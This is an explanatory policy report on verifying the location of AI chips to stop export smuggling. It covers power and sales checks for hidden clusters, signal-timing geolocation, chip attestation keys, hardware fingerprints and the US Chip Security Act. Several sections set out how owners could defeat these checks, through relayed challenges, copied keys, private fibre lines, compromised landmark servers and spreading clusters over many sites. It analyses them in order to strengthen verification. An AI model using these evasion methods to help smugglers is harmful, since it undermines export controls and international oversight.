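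Malaysia may go further. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Officials could check the two figures against each other. If a company has imported 5,000 H100s but its data centre draws only 1 MW, most of the chips are switched off or somewhere else. The company might still be installing them, so the mismatch would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove smuggling.

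### Finding a cluster that nobody declared

A government could start looking for unregistered clusters by checking sales records. If manufacturers have sold 500,000 advanced chips to companies in a country, and the registered clusters contain 400,000, the other 100,000 are elsewhere. Most of these could be in legal clusters below the registration threshold. The comparison wouldn't show officials where the chips are, but it would help them decide which buyers to question.

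A government can also ask power companies which customers on its territory use more than, say, 50 MW, and compare the answers with building permits and the register. The existence of a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be very difficult to hide from such a search. Its owner would do better to admit to having a data centre and claim that it did ordinary cloud computing.

Satellite images can show a large data centre being built, and infrared images can show the heat it gives off, but neither reliably shows which chips are inside. Some new AI chips need liquid cooling, which may look distinctive, but Scher and Thiergart note that others, including some H100s, can use air cooling. They also cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity, and that AI accounts for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use.

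False alarms could therefore be a problem. Suppose 5 of those 500 data centres secretly contain large AI clusters. If a test based on power use detects 95 percent of secret clusters and wrongly flags 5 percent of other sites, it will probably find all five but also flag about 25 sites without one. Inspectors could manage 30 visits. If the test wrongly flags 20 percent of other sites, inspectors face about 100 false alarms.

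Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth because, according to Ansari, no published study has measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. It could mistake climate simulations and financial modelling for training, since they can also use a lot of power for long periods. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but it used measurements from inside data centres whose operators cooperated. No systematic test has shown how well it works when an operator disguises the training.

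People may be a better source of evidence than images. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to be effective, and such programmes have worked in other fields. A large cluster needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom could report it. The risk of being reported deters a private company more than a government that can threaten its own citizens.

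### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that checking declared sites is very different from finding undeclared ones. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none is missing. Iraq had joined the treaty, and through the 1980s IAEA inspectors found its declared material in order.

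After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre that IAEA inspectors had regularly visited. Their ordinary inspections concentrated on the nuclear material Iraq had declared and didn't cover every building at the site.

An inspector might likewise confirm that every AI chip in a declared hall is present while another 20,000 run in a building next door. A perfect inspection record at declared sites is good evidence that nobody has removed the declared chips, but very poor evidence that no undeclared chips exist.

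The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept this voluntary agreement must declare more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take samples. A few particles on a cloth can show that someone has enriched uranium in a building, even if the equipment is gone. AI chips leave no comparable residue. If a company clears a server room before an inspection, the inspector may see oversized cables and cooling pipes but be unable to tell how many chips were there. Inspectors of computing clusters would therefore need to arrive faster than nuclear inspectors and rely more on records of chip production and sales.

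### When the state hides the cluster

Hidden clusters would be a harder problem for an international agreement to limit AI training than for domestic regulation. A government looking for a company's secret cluster can use the power company's records, the planning office and the courts. But a government that is hiding a cluster controls all of these and can give foreign inspectors false information.

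A state also has more places to hide a cluster. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that spreads 100,000 H100s across 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would need only about 6 MW, which many existing data centres could supply. They estimate that American naval reactors can each produce tens of megawatts or more, so a state with similar reactors would not have to use the public grid. Training across so many sites might cost more, but a government determined to break the agreement could probably afford an extra 30 percent.

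Hiding a cluster will also get easier, because each year's chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's. If this trend continues for three years, a site with the same computing power as 5,000 H100s would need only about 1.5 MW.

A treaty that covered only single sites above 10^20 operations per second would miss all 20 of these. Including them would require a threshold at least 20 times lower. Inspectors would then want to enter many more data centres, including some that run a government's classified networks. Few governments would readily agree to that.

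Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Like Shavit and Baker, they would have inspectors monitor production. The inspectors would then follow the chips to declared sites, where cameras would show whether any left. The inspections need no new hardware, so they could begin immediately if governments let foreign inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart would still watch for new data centres, and they think focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where owners are less able to hide.

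This approach is convincing for chips made after it starts but, like a chip register, weaker for chips made earlier. A state with a million chips could declare 900,000 and hide the other 100,000 at secret sites. If the state makes its own chips, it might have the only records of its earlier production.

Ansari argues that equipment for monitoring chips should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves visible signs, and compares this to the IAEA's approach. Inspectors don't need to make cheating impossible, but other governments would have to decide how to respond to a broken seal or a refused visit. Russia showed with its leased airliners that a state can openly ignore a register if it is willing to accept the consequences.

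## How can signal delays show where a chip is?

A trusted server can show that a chip is nearby by timing the chip's reply, because no signal travels faster than light. A server in Singapore could rule out China as a chip's location this way, but a server in Gdansk would struggle to rule out Kaliningrad, which is only about 100 kilometres away. Most tests of the method have used ordinary internet machines, and very few published results come from AI chips.

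### Satellites and internet addresses

The most precise ways to locate a device are also easy to fake. In good conditions a satellite receiver can find its position to within about three metres, but the verifier has to trust the position the device reports. IAPS cites researchers who spoofed GPS receivers with about $200 of equipment. A receiver also may not work in a data centre, because the walls often block satellite signals, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

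An internet address shows which network a machine uses, and several companies sell databases that match addresses to places. *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) describes these databases as full of errors and too rarely updated for research. A machine's owner can also hide its address with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through a server somewhere else, so a machine in Shenzhen can appear to be in Singapore.

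Timing is much less precise, but the verifier takes the measurement. Routing traffic through another country doesn't help a smuggler much, because the detour delays the reply.

### From a reply time to a distance

Suppose a server sends a message and receives the chip's reply *t* milliseconds later. The signal has covered the distance between them twice, so the chip can be no further away than:

distance ≤ (*t* ÷ 2) × *v*

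Here *v* is the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. The limit holds even if the message and the reply take different routes, since a detour can only lengthen the total time.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. If the signal might have travelled partly by radio or laser, a verifier can use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives a limit of 900 kilometres. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point, so both limits rule it out. The chip could still be in Singapore, most of peninsular Malaysia or much of Sumatra, so this one reply doesn't show which country it is in.

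The same formula gives the slowest reply that still rules out a place. To rule out mainland China, a server in Singapore must receive a reply within 20 milliseconds at the fibre speed, or about 13 at the vacuum speed. To rule out Kaliningrad, the limits for a server in Gdansk are 1 millisecond and about two-thirds of a millisecond.

Those times have to include everything the machines do before the reply gets back. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the calculated distance, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed. This hardly matters in Singapore, but in Gdansk one extra millisecond uses up the whole allowance.

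Checking the chip's identity can take much longer than that. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a way to recognise a chip by its hardware fingerprint, and each run took about 2.9 seconds. If the running time varied by 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance would be uncertain by 2,900 kilometres.

### How a measurement would work

A later IAPS design note proposes that the verifier rent landmark servers in commercial data centres, with more of them near the borders of forbidden countries. Each server should connect directly to the internet providers that chip owners use, because a cloud company's private network can add delays.

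First, the servers measure how long messages take to travel between them. Because the verifier knows where each server is, this calibration shows how fast signals actually travel. Cho and colleagues used the fastest speed they measured between any two of their servers, 153 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, a 6-millisecond reply puts a chip within about 460 kilometres instead of 600. IAPS prefers a method from Sheng and colleagues (2024), which plots the greatest likely distance for each delay as a curve, with about 95 percent of the measured pairs below it. The verifier has to redo the calibration regularly, because the delay on a long route usually stays stable only for hours or days.

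Firewalls normally block the messages, so the chip's owner has to let them in. Most AI chips can't manage the connection themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server passes on replies that the chip has signed with its secret key. Some data centres keep sensitive machines off the internet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists these isolated machines among the unsolved problems.

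Each server would then time the chip's reply about 20 times in a row and keep the shortest time. Congestion can only add delay, so the shortest time is closest to the true travel time. If four replies take 6, 7, 9 and 14 milliseconds, their average of 9 gives a distance of 900 kilometres, while the shortest gives 600. IAPS used averages in its Japanese example, so its circles are probably wider than necessary.

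Measurements from several servers narrow the area further. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers servers in Singapore and Penang in 5 milliseconds each. It must be within 500 kilometres of both, which excludes Singapore, Thailand and most of Indonesia but not part of Sumatra. A 1-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would be enough on its own to show that the chip is in Malaysia, because no land outside Malaysia is within 100 kilometres of the city.

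Using more servers also makes it more likely that at least one circle will be too small to include the chip. With a 95 percent curve, each circle has about a 5 percent chance of being too small. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten circles is too small is about 40 percent. A method that required all ten to overlap would often exclude the chip's real location, so the method from Sheng and colleagues allows for some bad measurements.

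Finally, IAPS would repeat the whole process over hours or days and flag a chip only if it kept producing suspicious results.

### How close the servers must be

Internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 kilometres instead of about 7,500. It also found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds round trip, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. Repeating the measurement doesn't remove the extra delay if every message takes the same detour.

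The best remedy is a server close to the chip. How close it must be depends on three things: the distance *b* from the server to the nearest forbidden territory, the speed *s* at which signals really cover ground, and the speed *v* that the verifier assumes. An honest chip can prove that it is outside the forbidden territory only if its distance from the server is less than:

*b* × *s* ÷ *v*

In IAPS's Japanese example, the signal covered the roughly 400 kilometres between Tokyo and Osaka at about 86 kilometres per millisecond. At that pace, a server in Singapore could clear chips up to 860 kilometres away if the verifier assumes signals travel at the fibre speed, or 570 kilometres away if it assumes the vacuum speed. A server in Gdansk could clear chips only within 43 kilometres at the fibre speed or 29 at the vacuum speed, and these distances shrink once the machines' own delays are included.

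*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a forum post, makes a similar calculation but assumes much slower signals, which take 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, or 33 kilometres per millisecond. If the nearest forbidden border is 900 kilometres away and the verifier uses the speed of light in a vacuum to calculate the chip's maximum distance, the server has to be within 100 kilometres of the chip.

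Honest chips may therefore often fail the strict vacuum-speed test. After "a moderate amount of experimentation" with real signal times, IAPS thinks this could happen in more than half of cases. It doesn't say how many routes it tried, so the figure is rough. In its Tokyo example, switching from the fibre speed to the vacuum speed raises the distance limit from 933 to 1,400 kilometres. The larger area includes parts of eastern China, so an honest chip that passed at the fibre speed now fails.

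More servers would reduce these false alarms in most places, but timing cannot reliably distinguish sites a few kilometres apart across a border, such as between Johor and Singapore. Each kilometre adds only a hundredth of a millisecond to the round trip in fibre. For data centres near forbidden countries, IAPS suggests adding digitally signed satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system. O'Gara and colleagues note that owners would probably have to install antennas, and that the system might also need a secure clock near the chip to detect replays of old signals.

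### What the tests found

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) located two rented Nvidia data-centre chips, a recent B200 and an older V100. The other tests in the table located ordinary internet machines. IAPS is the source for the figures from Sheng and colleagues and from the 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz, who built a system called VerLoc.

| Test | Machines located | Landmark servers | Result | AI chips? |
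|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz | Members of a decentralised network in Europe | 80, from a network of 3,500 | Median error under 100 km | No |
| Sheng and colleagues | Internet machines in the United States | 450 | Similar to VerLoc | No |
| Cho and colleagues | 559 VPN servers worldwide | 780, then smaller selections | 280 servers gave the same answers as all 780 | No |
| IAPS | Data-centre servers in Tokyo and Shanghai | 1, in Osaka | Ruled out China for Tokyo but not for Shanghai | No |
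| Alpay and Alpay | Rented machine with a B200 | 169 | Within 44 km of the claimed site | Yes, but they timed the host machine |
| Alpay and Alpay | Rented machine with a V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site | Yes, but they timed the host machine |

Europe and the United States are easy places to test this method because servers are plentiful and connections are fast. Results from there are weak evidence of how well it would work in Malaysia or Kazakhstan. Of the 780 servers that Cho and colleagues used, 438 were in Europe, 122 in Asia and only 18 in Africa.

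The VPN test is still the closest to the smuggling problem in one respect, because VPN companies have a commercial reason to misstate where their servers are. The test calculates how fast each message must have travelled if it went only as far as the nearest border of the claimed country. If the speed is more than 153 kilometres per millisecond, the claim is false. For example, a server that answers a computer in Amsterdam within 4 milliseconds can't be in Kenya.

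This method errs towards accepting claims, since most messages travel well beyond the nearest border. Cho and colleagues also tested whether smaller groups of servers gave the same answers as the full 780. Fourteen servers chosen at random did so in 90 percent of cases. Matching every answer took 280 servers, chosen partly at random and partly to spread them across places and network operators. The study therefore shows that a verifier can use far fewer servers without changing the result, but it doesn't show how often the result is right, because it didn't compare these answers with confirmed locations.

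Alpay and Alpay's experiment shows how much the nearest server matters. From a rented machine in Sofia, they first timed messages to 48 servers elsewhere and got replies from 30. The smallest circle put the machine within 3,168 kilometres of one server, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

For the B200, Alpay and Alpay instead had many small measuring devices around the world time the machine's replies. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 kilometres of it. The V100 had no such device nearby, and the smallest circle that the measurements placed it in had a radius of 298 kilometres. For both machines, the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried.

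However, they timed an open connection on the rented machine rather than a signed reply from the chip. They also checked their results against the sites the providers claimed, and there is no sign that anyone tried to deceive them. The experiment is good evidence that timing can locate a cooperative data centre, but two chips are too few to tell us much about the rate of false alarms.

Other people have tried the method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration, and CAIS Action Fund says working prototypes exist. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". None of these sources gives the number of chips involved or the size of the errors. Nvidia's monitoring software will also measure delays to servers that Nvidia runs, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification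 tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

A trial in Southeast Asia, with chips whose locations inspectors had confirmed in person, would be more useful than another test in Europe. It should include data centres with poor connections, since those are the most likely to be wrongly suspected.

### When an owner interferes with the timing

An owner who delays a chip's replies makes the circles larger, which widens the area where the chip could be. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Adding delays works best against methods that pick the single most likely point. If the verifier considers the whole area instead, the chip's real location stays inside it, because added delay only makes the area larger.

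IAPS proposes a hard time limit on replies, so that an owner gains nothing by slowing them. If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia has to reply to a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds and takes 40, the verifier treats it as possibly being in China. An honest owner with a bad connection will fail too, so the first response should be a repeat test or a video inspection, not a penalty. AI Frontiers points out that a delay so long that the chip could be anywhere in half the world would also be suspicious.

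Faster replies are more dangerous because they make a chip look closer than it is. A private fibre line can speed up replies by avoiding the detours and congestion of the ordinary internet. Suppose a chip is 1,000 kilometres from a server and its signals travel over such a line at the full 200 kilometres per millisecond. A verifier who assumes the calibrated speed of 153 kilometres per millisecond would wrongly conclude that the chip is within 765 kilometres. If the verifier assumes 200, the private line gives the owner no advantage. Calibration therefore reduces false alarms among honest owners but makes cheating easier.

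Radio and laser links can carry signals faster than fibre. Over the same 1,000 kilometres, a perfect link of this kind would make the chip seem to be within 667 kilometres of a server that assumed a signal speed of 200 kilometres per millisecond. IAPS expects that switching between fibre and radio would use up some of the time saved, and that records of the signal's route might reveal the use of radio. Some newer fibres have a hollow core in which light travels almost as fast as in a vacuum. Cho and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these were not yet usable over long distances, but the fibres could eventually make the 200-kilometre figure unsafe.

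A verifier can avoid all of these problems by assuming that signals travel at the vacuum speed of light wherever the distances allow it. This works in Singapore because no line could bring a reply from mainland China in much less than 13 milliseconds. In Gdansk, most chips that really are there would fail this stricter test. IAPS estimates that a private line from Kaliningrad would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which an organisation with a large cluster could afford.

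Someone could also take over a landmark server and make it report false times. IAPS cites a 2021 study in which control of a third of the servers shifted the apparent location by about 700 kilometres. Using more servers, keeping them in secure buildings, and using methods that tolerate some bad measurements all help. Servers inside China would give more precise results for chips nearby, but the Chinese authorities could get physical access to them. To test only whether a chip is outside China, the verifier should require fast replies at two or more servers, so that one compromised server isn't enough for a chip to pass.

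A landmark server's registered location can be wrong even when no one has attacked the server. One of the 169 measuring devices in the B200 test recorded a reply so fast that the device could not have been where its operator had registered it. Alpay and Alpay excluded the device because its result contradicted the rest.

An attacker might instead flood the servers with traffic so that they can't time the chips' replies. Many chips would then fail the location check at once, which should look more like an outage than smuggling. IAPS notes that most such attacks last only hours, so the verifier could test again the next day.

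Avellar and Grunewald give timing their top rating, "high", for being hard to evade. IAPS is more cautious and expects sophisticated opponents to evade it some of the time. The higher rating seems fair for a chip in Singapore or Brazil, provided the owner can't copy the chip's secret key to another machine, but it is too generous for a chip near the border of a country where it isn't allowed.

### What it would cost

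IAPS estimated in 2024 that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It thought several dozen servers would be enough, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 50 servers would cost between $375,000 and about $1.1 million over three years.

Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher figure of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, plus less than $1 million to develop the chips' software. They cite the 2024 IAPS paper for this, but that paper's total is far lower, and they don't show a calculation.

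The number of servers may explain part of the gap. AI Frontiers refers to research suggesting that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. At IAPS's rates, 500 servers would cost $1 million to $3.25 million a year to run, which only reaches the bottom of Avellar and Grunewald's range. Staff and stronger security might account for the rest, but neither source says so.

Either amount would be small per chip. If a million chips took part, even $12.5 million a year would be $12.50 per chip. The volume of messages also looks manageable. If three servers each timed a million chips 20 times a day, they would exchange about 700 messages a second in total. However, O'Gara and colleagues still consider it an open question whether the method can handle millions of chips.

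Following up the failures could cost more than the servers. If one chip in a thousand kept failing for innocent reasons, a million chips would produce 1,000 cases to investigate, about the number of end-use checks BIS carried out in 2021. Many of those chips would probably share a building and a bad connection, so one visit could clear hundreds of them.

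## How can a verifier know which chip is answering?

An Nvidia H100 can identify itself to a distant server by signing a message with a secret key that Nvidia put in the chip at the factory. A dummy server can't do this, but an owner with a well-equipped laboratory might be able to copy the key into another machine. Enclosures that would protect the key from the owner may take several years to develop. Researchers have tried identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead, but the main test covered only 24 chips.

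A timing check locates whichever device sends the reply. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur registers eight H200s, ships them to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in their place. That computer can answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. Unless the verifier also checks which device is answering, the H200s will still appear to be in Malaysia.

### A sticker, a plate and a key

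In the Super Micro case, the brokers allegedly needed only a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers to dummy servers. An aircraft's fireproof plate is harder to move, and a registry can compare it with the ownership papers, but someone has to be next to the aircraft to read it. A verifier can check a chip's secret key remotely, even from another country.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how a verifier can identify an individual H100. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different private key into each GPU, and only a security processor on the chip can use it. Nvidia also issues a certificate with the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature but not to forge one.

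Attestation is the procedure by which a chip uses its key to prove its identity and state:

1. The server sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The GPU puts the number in a report, together with measurements of its firmware (the built-in software that controls it), and signs the report.
3. The server checks the signature and the certificates behind it, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them.
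4. The server compares the measurements with Nvidia's published values for genuine firmware.

The random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer. The GPU derives its signing key partly from its firmware, so tampering with the firmware changes the key.

A healthy chip can still fail the last step. Nvidia has warned that a permanent memory repair on some H100-generation chips changes their measurements, which can make attestation fail. A verifier who gets a valid signature with an unexpected measurement should therefore ask about repairs before suspecting the owner.

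### The host computer in between

A valid signature proves that the chip's key signed this particular challenge. It doesn't show where the chip is, who owns it or what it is computing. The verifier has to infer the location from the timing of messages, which pass through the host, the ordinary computer in the same server.

A dishonest owner could have a host computer in Kuala Lumpur answer the timed message itself, forward the challenge to the real GPU in Shenzhen, and return the GPU's signature a moment later. The verifier would receive a genuine signature, but the timing test would locate the host instead of the GPU.

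To prevent this, the server has to time the signed reply itself, so that the trip to Shenzhen adds to the measured delay. But the GPU needs time to produce that reply, and each millisecond of uncertainty in the round trip adds about 100 kilometres to the possible distance.

One way to reduce the uncertainty is to do the slow work before the timed part. In the procedure that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip sets up an encrypted connection with the server before it answers the challenge. The identity check could happen during this set-up, leaving only a short calculation to time. The GPU would have to do that calculation with a secret that the host doesn't have. In Nvidia's present system, the GPU shares its session keys with driver software on the host, so either could answer.

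The verifier could also check the host. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a remote party checking signed reports from both the host's processor and the GPU, which Intel prefers to checking the GPU alone. If the host provably runs approved software, that software could refuse to forward challenges. But the verifier must then trust the host's protections too, and Gu and colleagues list many recent flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions. Two genuine signatures also don't prove that the processor and the GPU are in the same building.

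### When the owner is the attacker

Attestation on Nvidia's chips is part of a feature called confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the feature protects against "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device that records traffic between the processor and the GPU, but not against "sophisticated physical attacks".

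Gu and colleagues say the design does not cover attacks such as opening the chip's packaging to reach the circuits inside, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A cloud company would rarely do this to read a customer's data, but a smuggler has a stronger motive and can practise on broken chips for as long as necessary.

If a smuggler copied a chip's key, a device in Malaysia could answer every challenge on time and with a valid signature while the real chip worked in China. Timing couldn't expose the substitute, because it would be in Malaysia. Tee and Happel treat key extraction as possible but report no case of it on an Nvidia GPU.

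The economics of extracting keys give some protection, because each chip has its own key and one successful extraction hides only one missing chip. If the extraction destroys the chip, the smuggler has nothing left to sell. A software flaw that revealed keys would be much worse, because smugglers could use it on thousands of chips. Ansari points out that researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in SGX, an older Intel technology for protecting secrets from a computer's owner.

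Retired chips pose another risk. Maarten Bron of Keysight warned in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that someone could extract the identifying secrets from a discarded processor and make another device pose as it. A register that keeps the entries of scrapped chips would help expose such impersonation.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Their program makes many parts of the GPU race to add one to a shared counter and records the order in which they finish. The order varies from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint.

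Someone would run the program on each chip before sale and record the results. Later, a trusted server would have the chip run it again. If the result were always the same, the owner could save it and move the chip. Each run therefore starts from a seed, a number that changes which parts race and how long they wait, and so changes the fingerprint. The server would use each seed only once.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s. They ran it 10 times with each of 2 seeds on each chip, for 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the record made before sale and the other two as later checks. They then looked for the recorded fingerprint that best matched each check.

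| Method | Correct identification | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match from two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

In a separate test on 8 GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

These are good results for such a simple program, but the test only had to choose the best match among 24 known chips. A verifier would have the harder task of deciding whether an answer comes from the claimed chip or an unregistered one. Even if the error rate stayed at 1.2 percent, checking a million chips once each would produce about 12,000 errors. Tee and Happel expect that telling more chips apart would require more fingerprints of each one.

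Recording them would take the factory nearly 12 hours per chip if the server checked each chip every day for five years. That schedule would need 1,825 seeds, with eight runs per seed at about 2.9 seconds each. Monthly checks over the same period would need only about 23 minutes of recording per chip.

Tee and Happel also say that researchers still have to establish whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes. Alpay and Alpay found some encouraging evidence with a different fingerprint, which measures how quickly each part of a GPU can read from memory. They ran an Nvidia RTX 5090 at full load for six hours, and all 358 measurements stayed almost identical to the first. Their method also distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but two different models are easier to tell apart than two H200s.

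Security is the least certain part, because an owner might learn to predict a chip's answers without having the chip. Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprint programs and keeping some of them secret, so that an owner who can predict the answers to the known ones could still fail the next check.

The owner might also speed up the program. Cutting 20 milliseconds, less than 1 percent, from the 2.9-second run could hide a move from Singapore to the nearest part of mainland China.

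A verifier that takes the fingerprint separately from a quick timed reply can still be fooled. A device in Malaysia with a copied key could send the quick reply while the real chip in China calculated the fingerprint. Alpay and Alpay argue that their fingerprint prevents such a relay because another chip couldn't reproduce it. That seems too optimistic. Their certificate shows whether someone altered the fingerprint or the timing data afterwards, but the two could still have come from different machines.

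For now, fingerprints look more useful to an inspector who is in the room and can disconnect the server from the network. An inspector could also fingerprint chips that companies have already bought, since the program needs no new hardware. If owners did this unsupervised, they could record a different chip instead.

### Enclosures that detect tampering

Another approach is to make the key harder to reach. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish four kinds of anti-tamper protection. Tamper-proof hardware would defeat every relevant attacker, while tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some of them. Tamper-evident hardware shows an inspector that someone has interfered, and tamper-respondent hardware responds automatically, for example by erasing its keys.

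A tamper-respondent enclosure could have a mesh of sensors in its walls, or send radio waves around the inside and detect when the reflections change. These techniques have had little testing on AI chips. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip uses hundreds of watts and its enclosure has to let the heat out. The enclosure would also make repairs harder.

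False alarms would be expensive if each one disabled a chip. If each chip's enclosure had one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day.

The most ambitious design is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor the data going in and out. If someone broke into the enclosure, the system would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip. Ansari used published work to rate how ready this and other measures are.

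| Measure | Ansari's rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist |
| Chip register | Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Timing checks in software | Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Location checks in strongly tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype |
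| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype |

FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible but say that high physical security "could take several years". Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips more generally would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips have them. Tamper-evident seals are a more modest option, but they help only if someone inspects them in person.

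### What silence means

None of these methods can identify a chip that doesn't answer. The owner can cut the power or disconnect the network, and Nvidia's security design isn't meant to prevent either. Nvidia says its own monitoring software is optional and that customers install it themselves. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* reports that the software works with chips of the H100's generation but offers attestation only on newer ones.

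A smuggled chip may not respond to a verifier, but many lawfully held chips don't respond either. The verifier therefore needs a register of the chips that should respond, and a rule requiring owners to explain any that don't.

| Reason for silence | What the owner should report | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| In transit | Destination and expected arrival date | Require a first reply by a deadline |
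| In storage | Address of the warehouse | Visit, or ask for a chip at random |
| On an isolated network | Address of the data centre | Test the chip on site |
| Broken | Date of failure and any replacement | Ask to see the chip |
| Smuggled | Probably one of the reasons above | Apply the check for the reason given |

Normal failure rates can help an inspector spot a false explanation for missing chips. At the replacement rate in the American supercomputing centre described earlier, an owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If the owner reports 1,000 failures, the inspector should ask to see the broken chips. If a whole data centre stops answering, the likely cause is a power cut or a network fault, but it is more suspicious if 200 chips stop answering while the rest of the data centre keeps working.

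Among honest operators, the hardest to verify are those with isolated networks, which some AI developers use to protect their models from theft. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026), a draft internet standard that expired in September 2026, describes a check that would suit such networks. An auditor plugs a portable device into the machine and sends a random number, which the machine signs with its key. The auditor then records the machine's position, down to the cabinet and shelf. For AI servers, the auditor should first disconnect all other cables, so that a dummy machine can't pass the number to a real server elsewhere to sign.

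An audit like this could stay valid for months, but the owner could move the machine the next day. Mark Tehranipoor, a co-founder of Caspia Technologies, told Semiconductor Engineering about a method in which neighbouring machines keep checking that they are still together. It could run inside an isolated network and detect when one server was moved, but not when the owner moved all the machines together.

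## What have governments and chip makers required, and what are the objections?

As of early December 2026, American exporters have no general legal duty to verify where AI chips are after delivery. BIS issued two major rules on AI chips in 2026, but both deal mainly with who uses the chips. The Chip Security Act would create such a duty, and Congress may add it to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has decided to make some foreign cloud companies run its tracking software.

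### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, after a House select committee on China reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, the same month that prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, said the charges showed that the country urgently needed the bill.

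The bill could become law most quickly as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported on 13 November that the bill was one of three chip-security bills that senators might include. Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiators expected to release the final text in December. On 30 November Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said the defence bill should contain restrictions to keep advanced technology from China, according to the news agency IANS. Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act when Huang testified on 3 December, The Korea Times reports.

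A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them, which it identifies by their export classification codes. The Commerce Department could narrow the list to products sold for AI data centres, which might exempt powerful gaming cards. The committee changed at least some of the draft's wording before it voted.

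The draft would require the checks before anyone exported a chip, reexported it or transferred it within a foreign country. A company in Malaysia that already has 1,000 chips would not have to do anything unless it sold them on or sent them abroad.

Commerce could accept any of four kinds of evidence:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certificates from an American company or its subsidiary that it can account for all its chips, if Commerce is satisfied that it keeps secure control of them;
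- timing of the chip's replies to a landmark server;
- another method that shows the location "with significant confidence".

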